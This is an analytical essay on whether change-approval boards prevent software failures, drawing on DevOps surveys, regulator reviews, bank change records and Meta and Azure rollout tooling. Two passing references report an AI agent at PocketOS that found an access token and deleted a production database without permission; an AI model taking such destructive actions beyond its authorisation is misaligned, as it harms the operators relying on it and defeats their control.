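The explanation may be the way DORA scored the answers. An appendix shows that a fail rate of 0–15% scores 6 and a rate of 76–100% scores 1, so a high score means few failures. A negative correlation with that score would mean more failures. *Accelerate* had earlier used the phrase this way, describing external approvals as "negatively correlated with lead time" to mean that lead times were longer.

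This still doesn't settle the matter, because the sentence cites the 2014 report, which found only a negligible reduction in failed changes. That finding doesn't support DORA's claim if DORA meant more failures. If DORA meant fewer, the effect was in the right direction but too small to matter.

LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, takes the sentence to mean worse failure rates and tells its readers that heavy change management "actually increased risk". That claim is too strong even on the less literal reading, because a correlation can't show that the approvals increased risk. The 2019 report's plainer statement that DORA found no evidence of lower fail rates would be better to quote.

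### How waiting for approval could cause failures

DORA suggests that external approval might make releases fail more often by making them larger. If every release needs a board's approval, a team will release less often and put more into each release, which makes each one riskier.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose each small change has a probability *p* of containing a fault that would cause an incident, and that faults are independent. A release containing *n* changes then fails with probability:

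1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Take a team that makes 80 small changes a month, 2% of them faulty:

| Changes per release | Releases a month | Chance that a release fails | Expected faulty changes a month | Expected failed releases a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 33% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 80 | 1 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The change fail rate rises from 2% to 80%, even though the team writes the same code with the same faults and the number of failed releases halves. Teams with big releases therefore have high fail rates partly because the rate is measured per release, and a big release has more chances to go wrong.

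Larger releases cause harm in other ways. When a release of 80 changes fails, the team has 80 possible causes to investigate instead of one, and reversing the release also removes the other 79 changes, which may have been fine. Changes can also conflict with each other, and the table does not account for conflicts among the 3,160 possible pairs in a release of 80.

DORA tested whether more approvals led to slower processes, larger and less frequent releases, and higher failure rates. It reports that its data supported this, but gives no figures for the separate steps. Batch size is also hard to measure, so Forsgren and colleagues used deployment frequency as a proxy. If DORA did the same in 2019, it found that teams with more approvals released less often and had more failures. Larger batches could explain that pattern, but other causes could too.

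The mechanism is also hard to reconcile with the book's finding that external approval had no correlation with change fail rate. Suppose that waiting for a board leads a team to put 20 changes in each release instead of ten. With the same 2% fault rate per change, the share of releases that fail should rise from 18% to 33%. The board would have to catch about half of the faulty changes to keep that share at 18%. So if approval leads to larger releases that would otherwise fail more often, but teams with approval have no higher fail rate, the approvers must be catching some faulty changes. Alternatively, one of the two findings may be wrong, or too imprecise to combine with the other in this way.

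An approval board delays changes, but it doesn't have to make releases larger, because the board can approve each small change separately and the team can release each one separately. Teams are tempted to combine changes because each request takes work, such as filling in a form and sending someone to the meeting. A company that wants to keep its board could reduce that work and check whether its releases get smaller.

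### Which came first, the failures or the approvals?

All these surveys are cross-sectional, so they compare different teams at one time instead of following the same teams before and after a change in their approval process. This is a serious problem because companies often adopt approvals in response to failures. DORA itself warns that organisations with unstable systems tend to add more process and heavier approvals.

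Suppose one firm sets up an approval board that lowers its change failure rate from 30% to 20%, while a second firm has never had a board and has always had a rate of 20%. A survey taken afterwards would find no difference between their failure rates, even though the board cut the first firm's rate by a third. If the board had lowered the rate only to 25%, the survey would make it look harmful.

The bias could also run the other way. A bank might have an approval board because its regulator expects one, and might also test its software unusually carefully. Its low failure rate would then make the board look more effective than it was.

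Other features of a company can affect both its approvals and its failures. In the 2019 survey, organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones. DORA blames this partly on heavyweight processes and partly on tightly connected systems, in which a change to one part can break another. Tightly connected systems are also a reason to have an approval board, because teams that depend on each other need coordination. A firm with such systems may therefore have more approvals and more failures without either causing the other. DORA included company size in its statistical model, which helps, but size is only a rough guide to how connected a firm's systems are.

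Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge in their chapter on methods that causal analysis generally requires randomised studies and that they didn't have the data for it. Instead, they predicted relationships from a theory and tested whether the answers fitted. But they describe the relationships they found with words such as "drives" and "impacts", which readers who skip that chapter will naturally take to mean cause and effect.

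DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations that already knew about DevOps. It also reports a 3% margin of error, but that calculation is only valid for a random sample, which this wasn't. Firms that know about DevOps and still keep a heavyweight board may be unusual in other ways, such as being halfway through a difficult reorganisation or having particularly old systems.

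The software developer Martin Fowler, who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate* and warmly recommends it, raised some of these points. He noted that the surveys capture people's perceptions, wondered how well the respondents represented the industry, and said he would be more confident once other teams had confirmed the results by different methods. He was also wary of confirmation bias because the conclusions matched much of what he already advocated.

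Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports the firm's own survey, which found that sending every change to a change advisory board (CAB) was not correlated with better availability, business results or change failure rates. The result comes from a different team and matches the earlier findings on failed changes. But it is another survey, so it shares many of their weaknesses.

Forrester also found that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. If respondents judged their own process, those whose systems rarely went down would probably have rated it highly whether or not it helped. Still, Forrester makes a fair point about how people use *Accelerate*, whose research compared centralised with decentralised approval and didn't test whether companies should manage changes at all.

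### Puppet's 2020 survey

Puppet (formerly Puppet Labs) continued its own series of reports after the original researchers left. For the 2020 edition, Puppet and CircleCI surveyed over 2,400 people. Puppet had an interest in promoting automation, though ServiceNow was one of the sponsors.

The report defines "orthodox" approval by four features: a committee approves changes, several levels of management have to agree, changes can happen only at set times, and the person who requests a change can't carry it out. Puppet and CircleCI sorted companies into four groups by how much they relied on orthodox approval and on automation.

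| Group | Orthodox approval | Automation | Typical company | Share with highly effective change management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operationally mature | High | High | Medium-sized by revenue | 3% |
| Governance-focused | High | Low | Large | 11% |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | Small | 20% |
| Engineering-driven | Low | High | Small | 32% |

The operationally mature and engineering-driven companies both automate a lot, but the group with less orthodox approval did better. The same is true of the governance-focused and ad hoc companies, which both automate little. In both comparisons, though, the companies with less approval were also smaller. Puppet and CircleCI found that as companies took on more staff, success and efficiency tended to fall and orthodox approval tended to increase.

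Their measure of effectiveness combines how successfully companies carry out changes, how efficient the process is, and how well employees think it works. The first of these includes both change failure rate and deployment frequency, so a company that releases rarely can score low even if few of its changes fail. But the operationally mature companies had a lower change success rate as well as less frequent releases, which is some evidence that their approvals weren't preventing failures.

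#### An efficiency score that counts approvals

In the report, 9% of companies with little orthodox approval had a highly inefficient process, compared with 58% of those with a medium amount and 83% of those with a lot.

Some of that difference follows from how efficiency and orthodox approval were defined. Puppet and CircleCI counted needing only one approval as one of five signs of efficiency. One of the four features of orthodox approval was needing approval from several levels of management, so a company with that feature automatically scores lower on efficiency. Another of the five signs was a mandatory wait of less than two weeks, which is harder to achieve if changes can happen only at set times.

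The other three criteria are more informative. They cover whether changes go in correctly without the team having to reverse them, whether the approver has the right skills, and how much time people spend on documentation. Without separate results for each criterion, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 9% and 83% would remain if the overlapping criteria were left out. Some of it probably would, since forms and meetings take time.

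#### Rubber stamps and confidence

Respondents at operationally mature companies reported that approvers often passed changes without properly considering them, and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. If an approver would catch 40% of faulty changes when reading carefully but reads only a quarter of them, the catch rate is just 10%. This affects how to interpret all the surveys, because asking whether a company has a board doesn't show how carefully that board reviews changes.

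Rubber-stamping can't be the whole explanation, because governance-focused companies mostly followed their procedures and also scored very low on carrying out changes successfully. The careless boards are still relevant evidence for a company deciding whether to set up a board, because its own may well become careless.

Of the four groups, employees at the operationally mature companies were the most likely to believe that the process reduced risk and downtime, even though those companies had some of the worst results. Puppet and CircleCI suggest that people who put a lot of effort into a process and produce many documents for it tend to assume it has improved things.

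Engineering-driven companies, by contrast, had the best results but less confidence in their process. The report gives a plausible reason. A company that makes 500 changes a week with a 1% failure rate has, on average, one failure every working day, which feels like a lot even though 99% succeed. Staff opinion is therefore a poor measure of whether approvals work. This also weakens Puppet's own measure of effectiveness, a third of which is based on employees' opinions.

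Companies with heavy approvals did better at fixing critical security weaknesses quickly. Among companies that had adopted DevOps practices most fully, 75% of the operationally mature ones could fix such a weakness within a day, compared with 60% of the engineering-driven ones. Puppet and CircleCI think this is because operationally mature companies value keeping their systems running over releasing new features. A company can evidently have a slow process for ordinary changes and still fix urgent problems quickly.

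### What a company can conclude from the surveys

DORA's guidance on change approval still relies on the 2019 report and cites no later test of the question. The numbers people quote today therefore describe software teams between 2013 and 2019, before AI agents were proposing changes.

A company that wants to release software faster has good reason to stop sending every change to an outside approver. Outside approval was linked to slower releases in several surveys, which makes sense because waiting for a meeting takes time. The surveys don't support the belief that an approval board reduces failures, so a company that keeps one for that reason would need its own evidence. Its employees' confidence in the process shouldn't count for much.

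Boards may still catch some faulty changes. None of the researchers measured what share of faulty changes boards stopped, and it can't be inferred from the change fail rate. The researchers also didn't ask how severe the failures were, and the change fail rate counts a slow web page and a lost database as one failure each. If a board let through a hundred minor faults but stopped one change that would have deleted the customer records, its fail rate would be almost the same as if it had let that change through too. Restore time would reflect some of that difference, but respondents estimating how long repairs "generally" take may leave out the rare disaster.

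The surveys also did not test the other jobs a board can do, such as coordinating teams. To find out whether a board catches bad changes, researchers would have to follow individual changes and record who reviewed each one, what the reviewer decided and what happened next. Ideally, they would also choose at random which changes went to the board. The surveys did neither, but companies keep records of their changes, and the UK's financial regulator has collected some.

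## What do records of real approvals show?

Records of real approvals show that approvers accept most of the proposals they receive, but not how many bad ones they stop. A change advisory board (CAB) that approves 90% of changes could be catching three-quarters of the bad ones or hardly any.

### A million changes at financial firms

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, reviews changes that 23 retail, wholesale and insurance firms made to their live systems in 2019. Its figures came from the firms' own change and incident records, whereas the DevOps surveys asked people to estimate how often their changes failed.

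| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share causing an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Major changes here are those that a firm considers high-risk or high-impact.

The review's totals don't quite agree. The FCA puts the number of changes at over a million, but an average of 35,000 at each of 23 firms makes 805,000, and 13,767 incidents at a rate of 1.6% implies about 860,000. An annex also mentions nearly 20,000 incidents. Four more firms supplied full logs, which may account for some of the difference. The figures for major changes are consistent, since 2,600 incidents from 68,000 changes is 3.8%. Dividing the two overall incident counts by a million changes gives rates of 1.4% and 2%, so on either count major changes failed roughly two to three times as often as changes in general.

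Change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the CAB rejected none all year. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) suggests that many boards act as "flight control", scheduling changes so they don't conflict, instead of checking whether each change is sound. An earlier, smaller pilot using four firms' records from 2018 also concluded that firms could use their boards more effectively.

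People at the FCA's workshops blamed the higher failure rate of major changes on their complexity and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts. The rate might have been higher still without a board, so it doesn't show that the boards were useless. But major changes caused only about a fifth of the 13,767 incidents, and even a perfect board that reviewed only major changes would not have prevented the rest.

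Emergency changes get a shortened review, yet they failed slightly less often than other changes. This is only weak evidence that the full review adds little. An emergency change often responds to an incident that is already open, and the FCA points out that staff may not open a second incident if the repair goes wrong. Some firms also classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies, compared with 3–5% overall. Engineers at those firms may have used the label to avoid a wait, in which case many of their emergency changes carried only ordinary risks.

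### What a 90% approval rate can mean

Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and approves 900. At the FCA's rate of 3.8%, about 34 of the 900 cause incidents. The board's catch rate depends on how many of the 100 rejected changes would have caused incidents, which the records don't show.

If the board rejected changes at random, about four of the 100 would have been bad, the same proportion as among the rest. It would have caught four out of 38, or about 10%. If every rejected change was bad, it caught 100 out of 134, or about 75%. In general, if *r* of the 100 rejected changes would have failed:

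catch rate = *r* / (*r* + 34)

| Rejected changes that would have failed | Bad changes among the 1,000 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 0% |
| 4 (random rejection) | 38 | About 10% |
| 20 | 54 | 37% |
| 100 | 134 | 75% |

The approval rate is the same in every row, but it does limit the share of bad changes a board can have caught. This limit falls quickly as boards approve more. If 3.8% of approved changes still fail, a board that approves 95% of changes can have caught at most 58% of the bad ones, and a board that approves 99% can have caught at most 21%.

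The true figure is probably well below 75%. To reach 75%, a board would have to reject only changes that were going to fail, and more than 13% of the major changes sent to it would have to be bad. But boards also reject changes because a form is incomplete or the date is inconvenient, and many of those changes would have worked.

*Using Process Mining to Improve Digital Service Delivery* (2024) lists the most common reasons why applicants in a security-screening process had to amend their forms. The top two were leaving out a middle name and typing the surname in the box for given names. An expired identity document, a more serious problem, came fourth. If boards mostly reject changes for similar paperwork errors, their catch rates are near the bottom of the table. But this is only weak evidence about boards, because a screening form is very different from a plan to upgrade a payment system.

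The vote also doesn't reflect improvements that engineers make because they expect questions from the board. Suppose they fix 30 serious faults this way while preparing 1,000 changes. The board then approves all 1,000, and 38 cause incidents. The approval rate is 100%, even though the prospect of the meeting prevented 30 of the 68 failures that would otherwise have occurred. The approval rate also leaves out changes that engineers withdraw after an awkward question from a board member, because the board never votes on them.

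A company could find out more by keeping every version of a request and the reason for each rejection. An engineer who hadn't taken part in the decisions could then read a sample of the rejected changes and judge which ones would have caused an incident. The engineer would sometimes be wrong, but could at least distinguish a request rejected because of a dangerous database upgrade from one rejected because of a missing signature.

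### What the better firms had in common

The FCA also looked for features that firms with better results shared. It scored each firm on the number, severity and length of the incidents its changes caused, and on whether customers noticed them.

Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year had proportionately fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer arrangements. Robust governance may well help, and the FCA takes this result as evidence that it does. But failures may lead firms to reorganise their governance, just as they may lead firms to set up approval boards, so firms with newer arrangements could have more incidents even if governance made no difference. Governance also includes much more than a CAB, such as oversight by directors, so we can't tell from this result whether the CAB contributed.

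Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better too. As with the DevOps surveys, part of this difference could come from counting failures per change. These firms were also more likely to have automated their releases and to have little legacy technology. The FCA found that firms with more legacy technology had more failed changes, so newer systems may explain some of the advantage of frequent releases.

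The review gives less support to DevOps as a whole. Firms that described more of their software development as DevOps had a slightly higher change failure rate, though the FCA says the sample was too small to be conclusive. The same caution should apply to the other comparisons between firms, because the million changes came from only a couple of dozen companies.

### Comparing changes with and without a board

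A more direct test would compare changes that went to a board with changes at the same company that didn't. Data from Rabobank, a Dutch bank, might allow this comparison. Van Dongen (2014) published the bank's change records in *BPI Challenge 2014* for a contest in process mining, which uses software records to study how processes actually run. One field marks whether a change needed CAB approval, and the bank also supplied incident records.

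Thaler, Knoch and colleagues (2014), in *ITIL Process and Impact Analysis at Rabobank ICT*, counted the changes that needed approval in each of the bank's risk classes. Their counts give these totals:

| Risk class | Changes | Needed CAB approval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 16,942 | 138 | 0.8% |
| Business | 1,011 | 211 | 21% |
| Major business | 49 | 25 | 51% |
| All | 18,002 | 374 | 2% |

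We found no analysis linking this field to later incidents, but the data are public and one may exist. The contest was about how changes affected the workload of the bank's support staff, so entrants had no particular reason to study the board.

Comparing the failure rates of changes that did and didn't go to the board would be misleading anyway, because riskier changes went to the board more often. Suppose that 1% of minor changes, 4% of business changes and 10% of major changes would fail without a board, and that the board halves these rates for the changes it reviews. With Rabobank's numbers, about 1.6% of the changes that went to the board would fail, compared with 1.1% of the rest. The board would look harmful even though it had prevented half the failures in each class of changes it reviewed.

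The usual remedy is to compare similar changes. All 138 minor changes that needed the board's approval were releases, so they can be compared with the 1,063 minor releases that didn't need it. If 2% of minor releases fail without the board, about 21 of the 1,063 should fail. About three of the 138 should fail if the board has no effect, and one or two if it halves the failure rate. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. The 138 releases were also probably riskier in ways that the class "minor" doesn't capture, because somebody had a reason for sending them to the board.

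The field also shows only that a change needed approval, not what the board decided or whether the engineer revised the plan first.

### Did approvers know which changes were risky?

More recent records come from ING, another Dutch bank. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 175,000 changes that ING put into production in the year to October 2023. A product owner, the person responsible for the software concerned, has to approve every production change. The approvers missed some 4,000 bad changes, about 2.4% of the total, which caused incidents in the bank's two highest priority levels. The data cover only changes that went ahead, so they don't show how many the approvers stopped.

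ING's approvers also see a risk score from 0 to 100. Software calculates it from rules about factors such as the change's complexity and the history of incidents, much like the calculator in ServiceNow. Kapel and colleagues tested how well the score separated changes that caused incidents from those that didn't. They used AUC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the AUC of ING's score was 0.55. Only 4% of the changes rated high-risk caused a serious incident.

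The study also reports that the score identified 56% of the relevant cases. This figure averages the results for harmful and harmless changes, weighted by the number of each. Because nearly 98% of changes were harmless, it mostly reflects how often the score gave a harmless change a lower rating, rather than the share of harmful changes it caught.

The approvers may have made the score look worse than it was. Suppose 6% of high-scoring changes would have failed, but approvers read them carefully, insisted on better tests and brought the rate down to 3%. The high-scoring changes would then fail about as often as the others, and an analyst would conclude that the score was almost useless, even though it had helped the approvers decide which changes to check closely.

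That probably isn't the whole explanation, because other methods did better on the same changes. The best machine-learning model by this measure, trained on eight months of earlier records, reached an AUC of 0.71. The records therefore contained warning signs that the bank's score didn't reflect. Even so, about 95% of the changes this model flagged were harmless, so approvers who relied on it would have spent most of their time on false alarms.

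If a company sends a board only the changes it scores as riskiest, and its risk score is no better than ING's, the board will review changes that are only slightly more dangerous than average, and most of the harmful ones may not reach it.

### Travel expenses at a university

Approvals of ordinary business requests are recorded more fully. ICPM's *BPI Challenge* (2020), another process-mining contest, used 2017 and 2018 travel expense records from Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. An employee's claim goes to the travel administration, then to the budget owner, then to a supervisor and occasionally to a director. If anyone rejects the claim, the employee can correct and resubmit it or give up.

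Klein, Lahann and colleagues (2020), in *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2020*, analysed the records:

| | Domestic trips | International trips |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,500 | 6,449 |
| Claims that employees resubmitted | 1,019 (10%) | 1,405 (22%) |
| Resubmitted claims that the university paid | 978 (96%) | 1,345 (96%) |
| Average time to approve a claim | 8 days | 11 days |

Only 365 of the domestic claims, or 3.5%, never received approval, and some of those were drafts that nobody had submitted. Approvers sent back about a tenth of the claims, but the final results don't show this because the university later paid almost all of those. The FCA's single approval rate for major changes could also include changes that were sent back and corrected before approval.

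A correction doesn't necessarily mean that an approver caught an improper claim, though. An employee who resubmits a claim may have removed a €600 hotel bill that the university shouldn't pay, or attached a missing receipt for a sandwich. The records also don't include a later audit of the claims that the university paid. Change records at least show which approved changes caused incidents, but an improper expense claim that is paid may never be noticed. So these records can't provide a catch rate either.

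The records do give a good idea of the delay. Approval took just over nine days on average, and payment took another three and a half. Three-quarters of claims were approved within ten days, but a few very slow ones raised the average. Klein and colleagues counted from the employee's first submission, so the total includes any time the employee spent correcting the claim. A nine-day wait is tolerable for a train fare but would make approval useless for an action such as restarting a faulty server.

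#### Approvals that nobody made

In 696 cases, the records show the administration approving a claim less than five seconds after the employee submitted it. Klein and colleagues doubt that people could react so fast and suggest that either the software approved the claim automatically or the same person submitted and approved it. Approvals by a supervisor and a director sometimes have the same timestamp to the second, which also suggests that software filled in one of them. The records don't distinguish between a person's decision and an automatic one.

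So the number of approvals is a poor guide to how much checking was done. A claim with three approvals may have had only one reader. Companies whose ServiceNow rules approve changes in a manager's name would have the same problem if they tried to measure how often their managers catch bad changes.

Some requests also bypassed the process. The university paid two domestic claims that nobody had approved. International trips need a permit in advance, but the records show a few trips starting, and even ending, before the permit's final approval. Those cases are less certain because the trip dates are estimates employees made when they applied.

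### The change that Swedbank's board never saw

Records of a board's decisions also leave out changes that should have gone to the board but didn't. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023) is a decision by Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, on one such change at Swedbank, the country's largest bank by number of customers.

In April 2022, Swedbank had to adapt one of its most important IT systems to new EU sanctions. The system supported 49 services, including online and mobile banking. On 28 April, staff made a mistake while changing its settings that stopped about 1.7 million deposits from reaching customers' accounts. As a result, almost 960,000 people saw the wrong balance and about 160,000 couldn't make payments, at the time of the month when most people in Sweden receive their salaries and pay their bills. The balances were correct again by the morning of 30 April,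 but the repair caused further errors, including cash deposits that appeared twice, which took the bank until 4 May to fix.

Swedbank's rules required the CAB to approve this change because staff were making it outside maintenance hours. Nobody asked the CAB to approve it, filed a formal change request, assessed the risks or wrote a plan for recovering from a failure. The system's supplier had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change, and the bank didn't tell it that the work was going ahead.

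Finansinspektionen fined Swedbank 850 million kronor, about $82 million according to Reuters' *Swedbank receives $82 mln administrative fine over lack of IT control* (2023). Swedbank argued that its procedures were adequate and that its controls normally worked well. The regulator replied that a bank must also make sure people follow its procedures. None of Swedbank's controls had detected that staff were skipping the process.

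The Swedbank outage can't show that the board would have failed to prevent the problem, because the board never had the chance. It therefore doesn't support the broad conclusion in the title of High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work*. The board's job included checking whether the timing was suitable, for example whether salaries were due, so it might well have moved the change to a quieter day. It might also have insisted on a recovery plan. Swedbank itself said that skipping the process probably made the fault slower to analyse and its effects worse.

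Someone entered the wrong settings by hand, and they could have done that just as easily after the board had approved a sound plan. This suggests that the board would have been more likely to limit the damage than to prevent the mistake.

The case also doesn't show how often people skip approval. Finansinspektionen investigated one incident and treated it as a single event, without finding that the bank regularly ignored its rules. But a board's approval rate leaves out every change that skipped the board, so a board could review every request perfectly while its company's worst failures came from changes it never saw.

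Swedbank's rule failed because staff could change the system without the board's approval, much as the agent at PocketOS could delete a database without anyone's permission. After the outage, the bank expanded its training on the change process and began building a function into the system to ensure that people follow the process. The function is more promising than the training if it blocks new settings that lack an approved change request, because then it will work even when staff are rushing to meet a legal deadline.

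## What catches bad changes where approval boards do not?

The best-documented way to catch a bad change is to release it to a small part of a system, measure what happens and stop if something breaks. Microsoft's software for doing this caught 155 critical failures in eight months. This method can't help when the harm is complete before anyone measures it, such as when a change deletes data. In those cases a company depends on earlier controls, such as a colleague reading the change itself before release.

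### The research that favoured change control

Several years before the DevOps surveys, the IT Process Institute, a small research firm in Oregon, studied whether controls make IT departments work better. The trade magazine Baseline reported that in the institute's first study, of 98 organisations, those with more controls tended to perform better. Tenable's *Security and IT Controls* reports that all the high performers had two controls that none of the low performers had: they monitored their systems for unauthorised changes, and they had set consequences for anyone who made one on purpose.

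Both controls assume that somebody authorises changes, but neither is an approval board. Monitoring software typically keeps a record of a system's approved files and settings, compares it with the live system and reports any difference. At Swedbank, this wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but it could have shown staff straight away that someone had changed the settings without a change request, giving them an obvious place to look. The study can't show that monitoring made the high performers better, because a department that spends its days repairing outages may have no time to monitor.

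The IT Process Institute's later, larger study, *IT Controls Performance Benchmark*, reports that 12 of 53 controls predict 60% of the variation in performance across more than 330 organisations. That is too much to be luck, since 53 controls unrelated to performance would be expected to "explain" only about 16% of the variation in a sample that size. But the same questionnaire covers both controls and performance, and a manager who thinks the department is well run may rate both highly. The benchmark's public description also doesn't name the 12 controls, so board approval may or may not be among them.

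A follow-up study of 341 organisations grouped common practices into 12 sets. Seven predicted top performance and five had no statistically significant effect, according to *IT Process Institute study shows specific change, configuration and release practices* (2007). Careful building, testing and reversal of releases had the broadest benefits. Tracking and overseeing changes were "necessary, but not sufficient on their own". Oversight presumably includes approval boards, so even research that favoured change control didn't find that approval alone made much difference. The IT Process Institute's *Change Configuration and Release Performance Study* also links better performance to separation of duties and restricted access to live systems. Access was not restricted in this way at PocketOS, where the agent found a token that let it delete the database.

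These studies had close links to Tripwire. It was one of four sponsors of the 2007 study, and Tenable names Tripwire's chief technology officer, Gene Kim, as lead researcher on the first study. Tripwire sold software for detecting changes, so the two controls that separated high performers from low ones were good for its business. Kim later co-wrote the 2014 DevOps report and *Accelerate*, which found no benefit from external approval. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the institute's results put testing and reversal ahead of oversight.

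### Review by a colleague

A colleague who reviews the connection-pooling change sees the setting itself, rather than the summary a board reads, and might notice that it allows ten connections when the application needs a hundred. This is one reason DORA prefers peer review.

It is hard to say how many faults reviewers catch. Reviewers also make code more readable and suggest better designs, so a change can attract many useful comments without anyone finding a fault in it. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues note in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that earlier studies linked the number of comments and the reviewer's experience to defects found after release, but had difficulty establishing cause and effect.

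They therefore ran a randomised trial at Meta, which scores each code change by how likely it is to cause an outage. The trial covered nearly 16,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual review. For the other half, Meta's software assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to proceed without a suitable approval, though they could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

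With the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by nearly 10%. Reviewers didn't reject significantly more changes, so counting rejections would not have shown the effect. The whole process took less than 0.5% longer.

The trial didn't measure outages, and it was probably too small to detect a modest reduction in them. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Meta's 2023 records, about nine in 1,000 of the riskiest 5% of changes caused an outage. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had about 70 outages. A halving would have been clear, but a 10% reduction would have been indistinguishable from chance variation.

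The lower risk scores are weaker evidence, because the model that produces them uses the author's test plan as well as the code. An author might lower the score just by describing the tests more fully.

#### Size and familiarity

Meta's review screen warns authors whose changes are longer than 80% of others and asks them to split the work. Shorter changes are easier to read, but length is a poor guide to danger. Renaming a variable in 2,000 places may be harmless, while one new line in a payment system can stop every payment. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which changes at Amazon's Prime Video would cause incidents. They scored each model from 0 to 1, with credit for finding risky changes and a penalty for false alarms. A model given only the size of each change scored 0.57, while one given only the complexity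 of the code scored 0.81. Removing size from the full model made almost no difference.

Familiarity with the code should matter too. Abreu and colleagues' simplest model predicted outages from the author's past experience, including whether the author had created the file. Reviewers also need to know the code, and engineers in the trial complained that the software often chose people who didn't. Meta changed the software to give more weight to reviewers' past work on the same files and with the same author, then ran a second trial. The new reviewers were more engaged, commenting about 10% more often and accepting about 8% more changes. Final risk scores didn't improve significantly, so the trial doesn't show that these reviewers caught more faults.

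### Holding only the riskiest changes

Meta can also use its risk score to decide which changes go ahead. Engineers trained a language model on hundreds of thousands of past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused a severe outage. The model uses a new change's title, test plan and code to estimate how likely the change is to cause one. Meta ranks changes by this estimate and holds those above a chosen threshold. An author can then revise the change, wait until the restriction ends or ask a manager for an exception.

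Abreu and colleagues tested this on 181,052 changes and 305 outages, all from after the training period. They compared the language model with logistic regression, a simpler method that uses facts such as the number of files changed.

| Changes held | Outages covered by holding changes at random | By logistic regression | By the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
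| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding 10% of the changes means holding about 18,100 of them, including the causes of about 129 outages. Only one held change in 140 would have caused an outage, so reviewers may well stop looking carefully.

The table also counts an outage as covered once Meta has held the change that caused it, but someone still has to find the fault. If reviewers find half the faults in held changes, the catch rate at the 10% level is about 21%, not 42%.

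More recent papers don't clearly improve on these figures. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure of over 40% and says that about two changes in 1,000 cause an outage. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) mentions catching 60% of harmful changes by flagging 10% of all changes, but as an example of what the score is meant to achieve, so this may be a target rather than a result.

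Liu and colleagues also tried to help reviewers find the fault by highlighting the two blocks of code that the model gave most weight to. In changes that had caused real outages, the highlights covered the faulty lines 54% of the time and made up about 26% of the changed lines. That is roughly twice as good as highlighting a quarter of the lines at random, but it would still point reviewers to the wrong place in nearly half the cases.

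#### Letting safe changes through

The score may be more useful for deciding which changes don't need extra attention. Meta used to stop nearly all changes at sensitive times, such as the week of Black Friday. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), over 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked went ahead during a major event in 2024, with "minimal production impact". The paper doesn't report how many incidents those changes caused.

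Meta now also lets some low-scoring changes go live without human review if they pass other automatic checks. Adams and colleagues report that the system has reviewed over 535,000 changes and let through about 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

The system deals mainly with changes that were unlikely to fail anyway, so this doesn't mean that automatic review is 50 times better than human review. In the 2024 test, the safer half of changes already caused outages only about an eighth as often as the riskier half. The other checks, or the routine nature of the work, may explain the rest of the difference. Experts examined every incident, and none was "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is ambiguous, but if it means that a human reviewer would have missed those faults too, Meta lost little by skipping human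 review.

#### Better figures from Prime Video

Kurup and colleagues' best model flagged 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were correct. Among 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents, that means about 127 warnings, ten of them false. A team could easily review that many changes carefully a second time.

Amazon hasn't yet tried the model on live decisions, and the test was easier than Meta's. Kurup and colleagues divided the changes into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting. The 149 risky changes also came from only 100 code reviews, so the model may sometimes have been trained on one part of a piece of work and tested on another. At ING, where a model was trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones, about 95% of its warnings were false. A company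 should probably expect results closer to ING's until it has tested a model on its own new changes.

A risk score also covers only the kinds of change it was built for. Meta says changes to settings, as opposed to code, are another large cause of incidents, and it is developing separate models for them. Turning on connection pooling is a settings change, and so was the mistake at Swedbank.

### Releasing to a few machines first

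A staged rollout releases a change to part of a system before the rest. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses software called Gandalf to watch these rollouts and stop bad ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, explain that release managers had previously relied on emails, approvals from several parties and their own experience, which became unworkable as Azure grew. A rollout now works like this:

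1. **Start small.** An update goes first to a test environment and two early groups of machines, called canary and pilot. It then goes to a lightly used region, a busier one and finally the paired regions, half at a time.
2. **Look for unusual faults.** Gandalf counts crashes, restarts and failed requests. It forecasts the normal number from the past 30 days and flags a count more than four standard deviations away.
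3. **Find the update responsible.** Azure has over 300 rollouts on a typical day, so Gandalf has to work out which one caused a fault. It compares when and where the fault appeared with when and where each update arrived.
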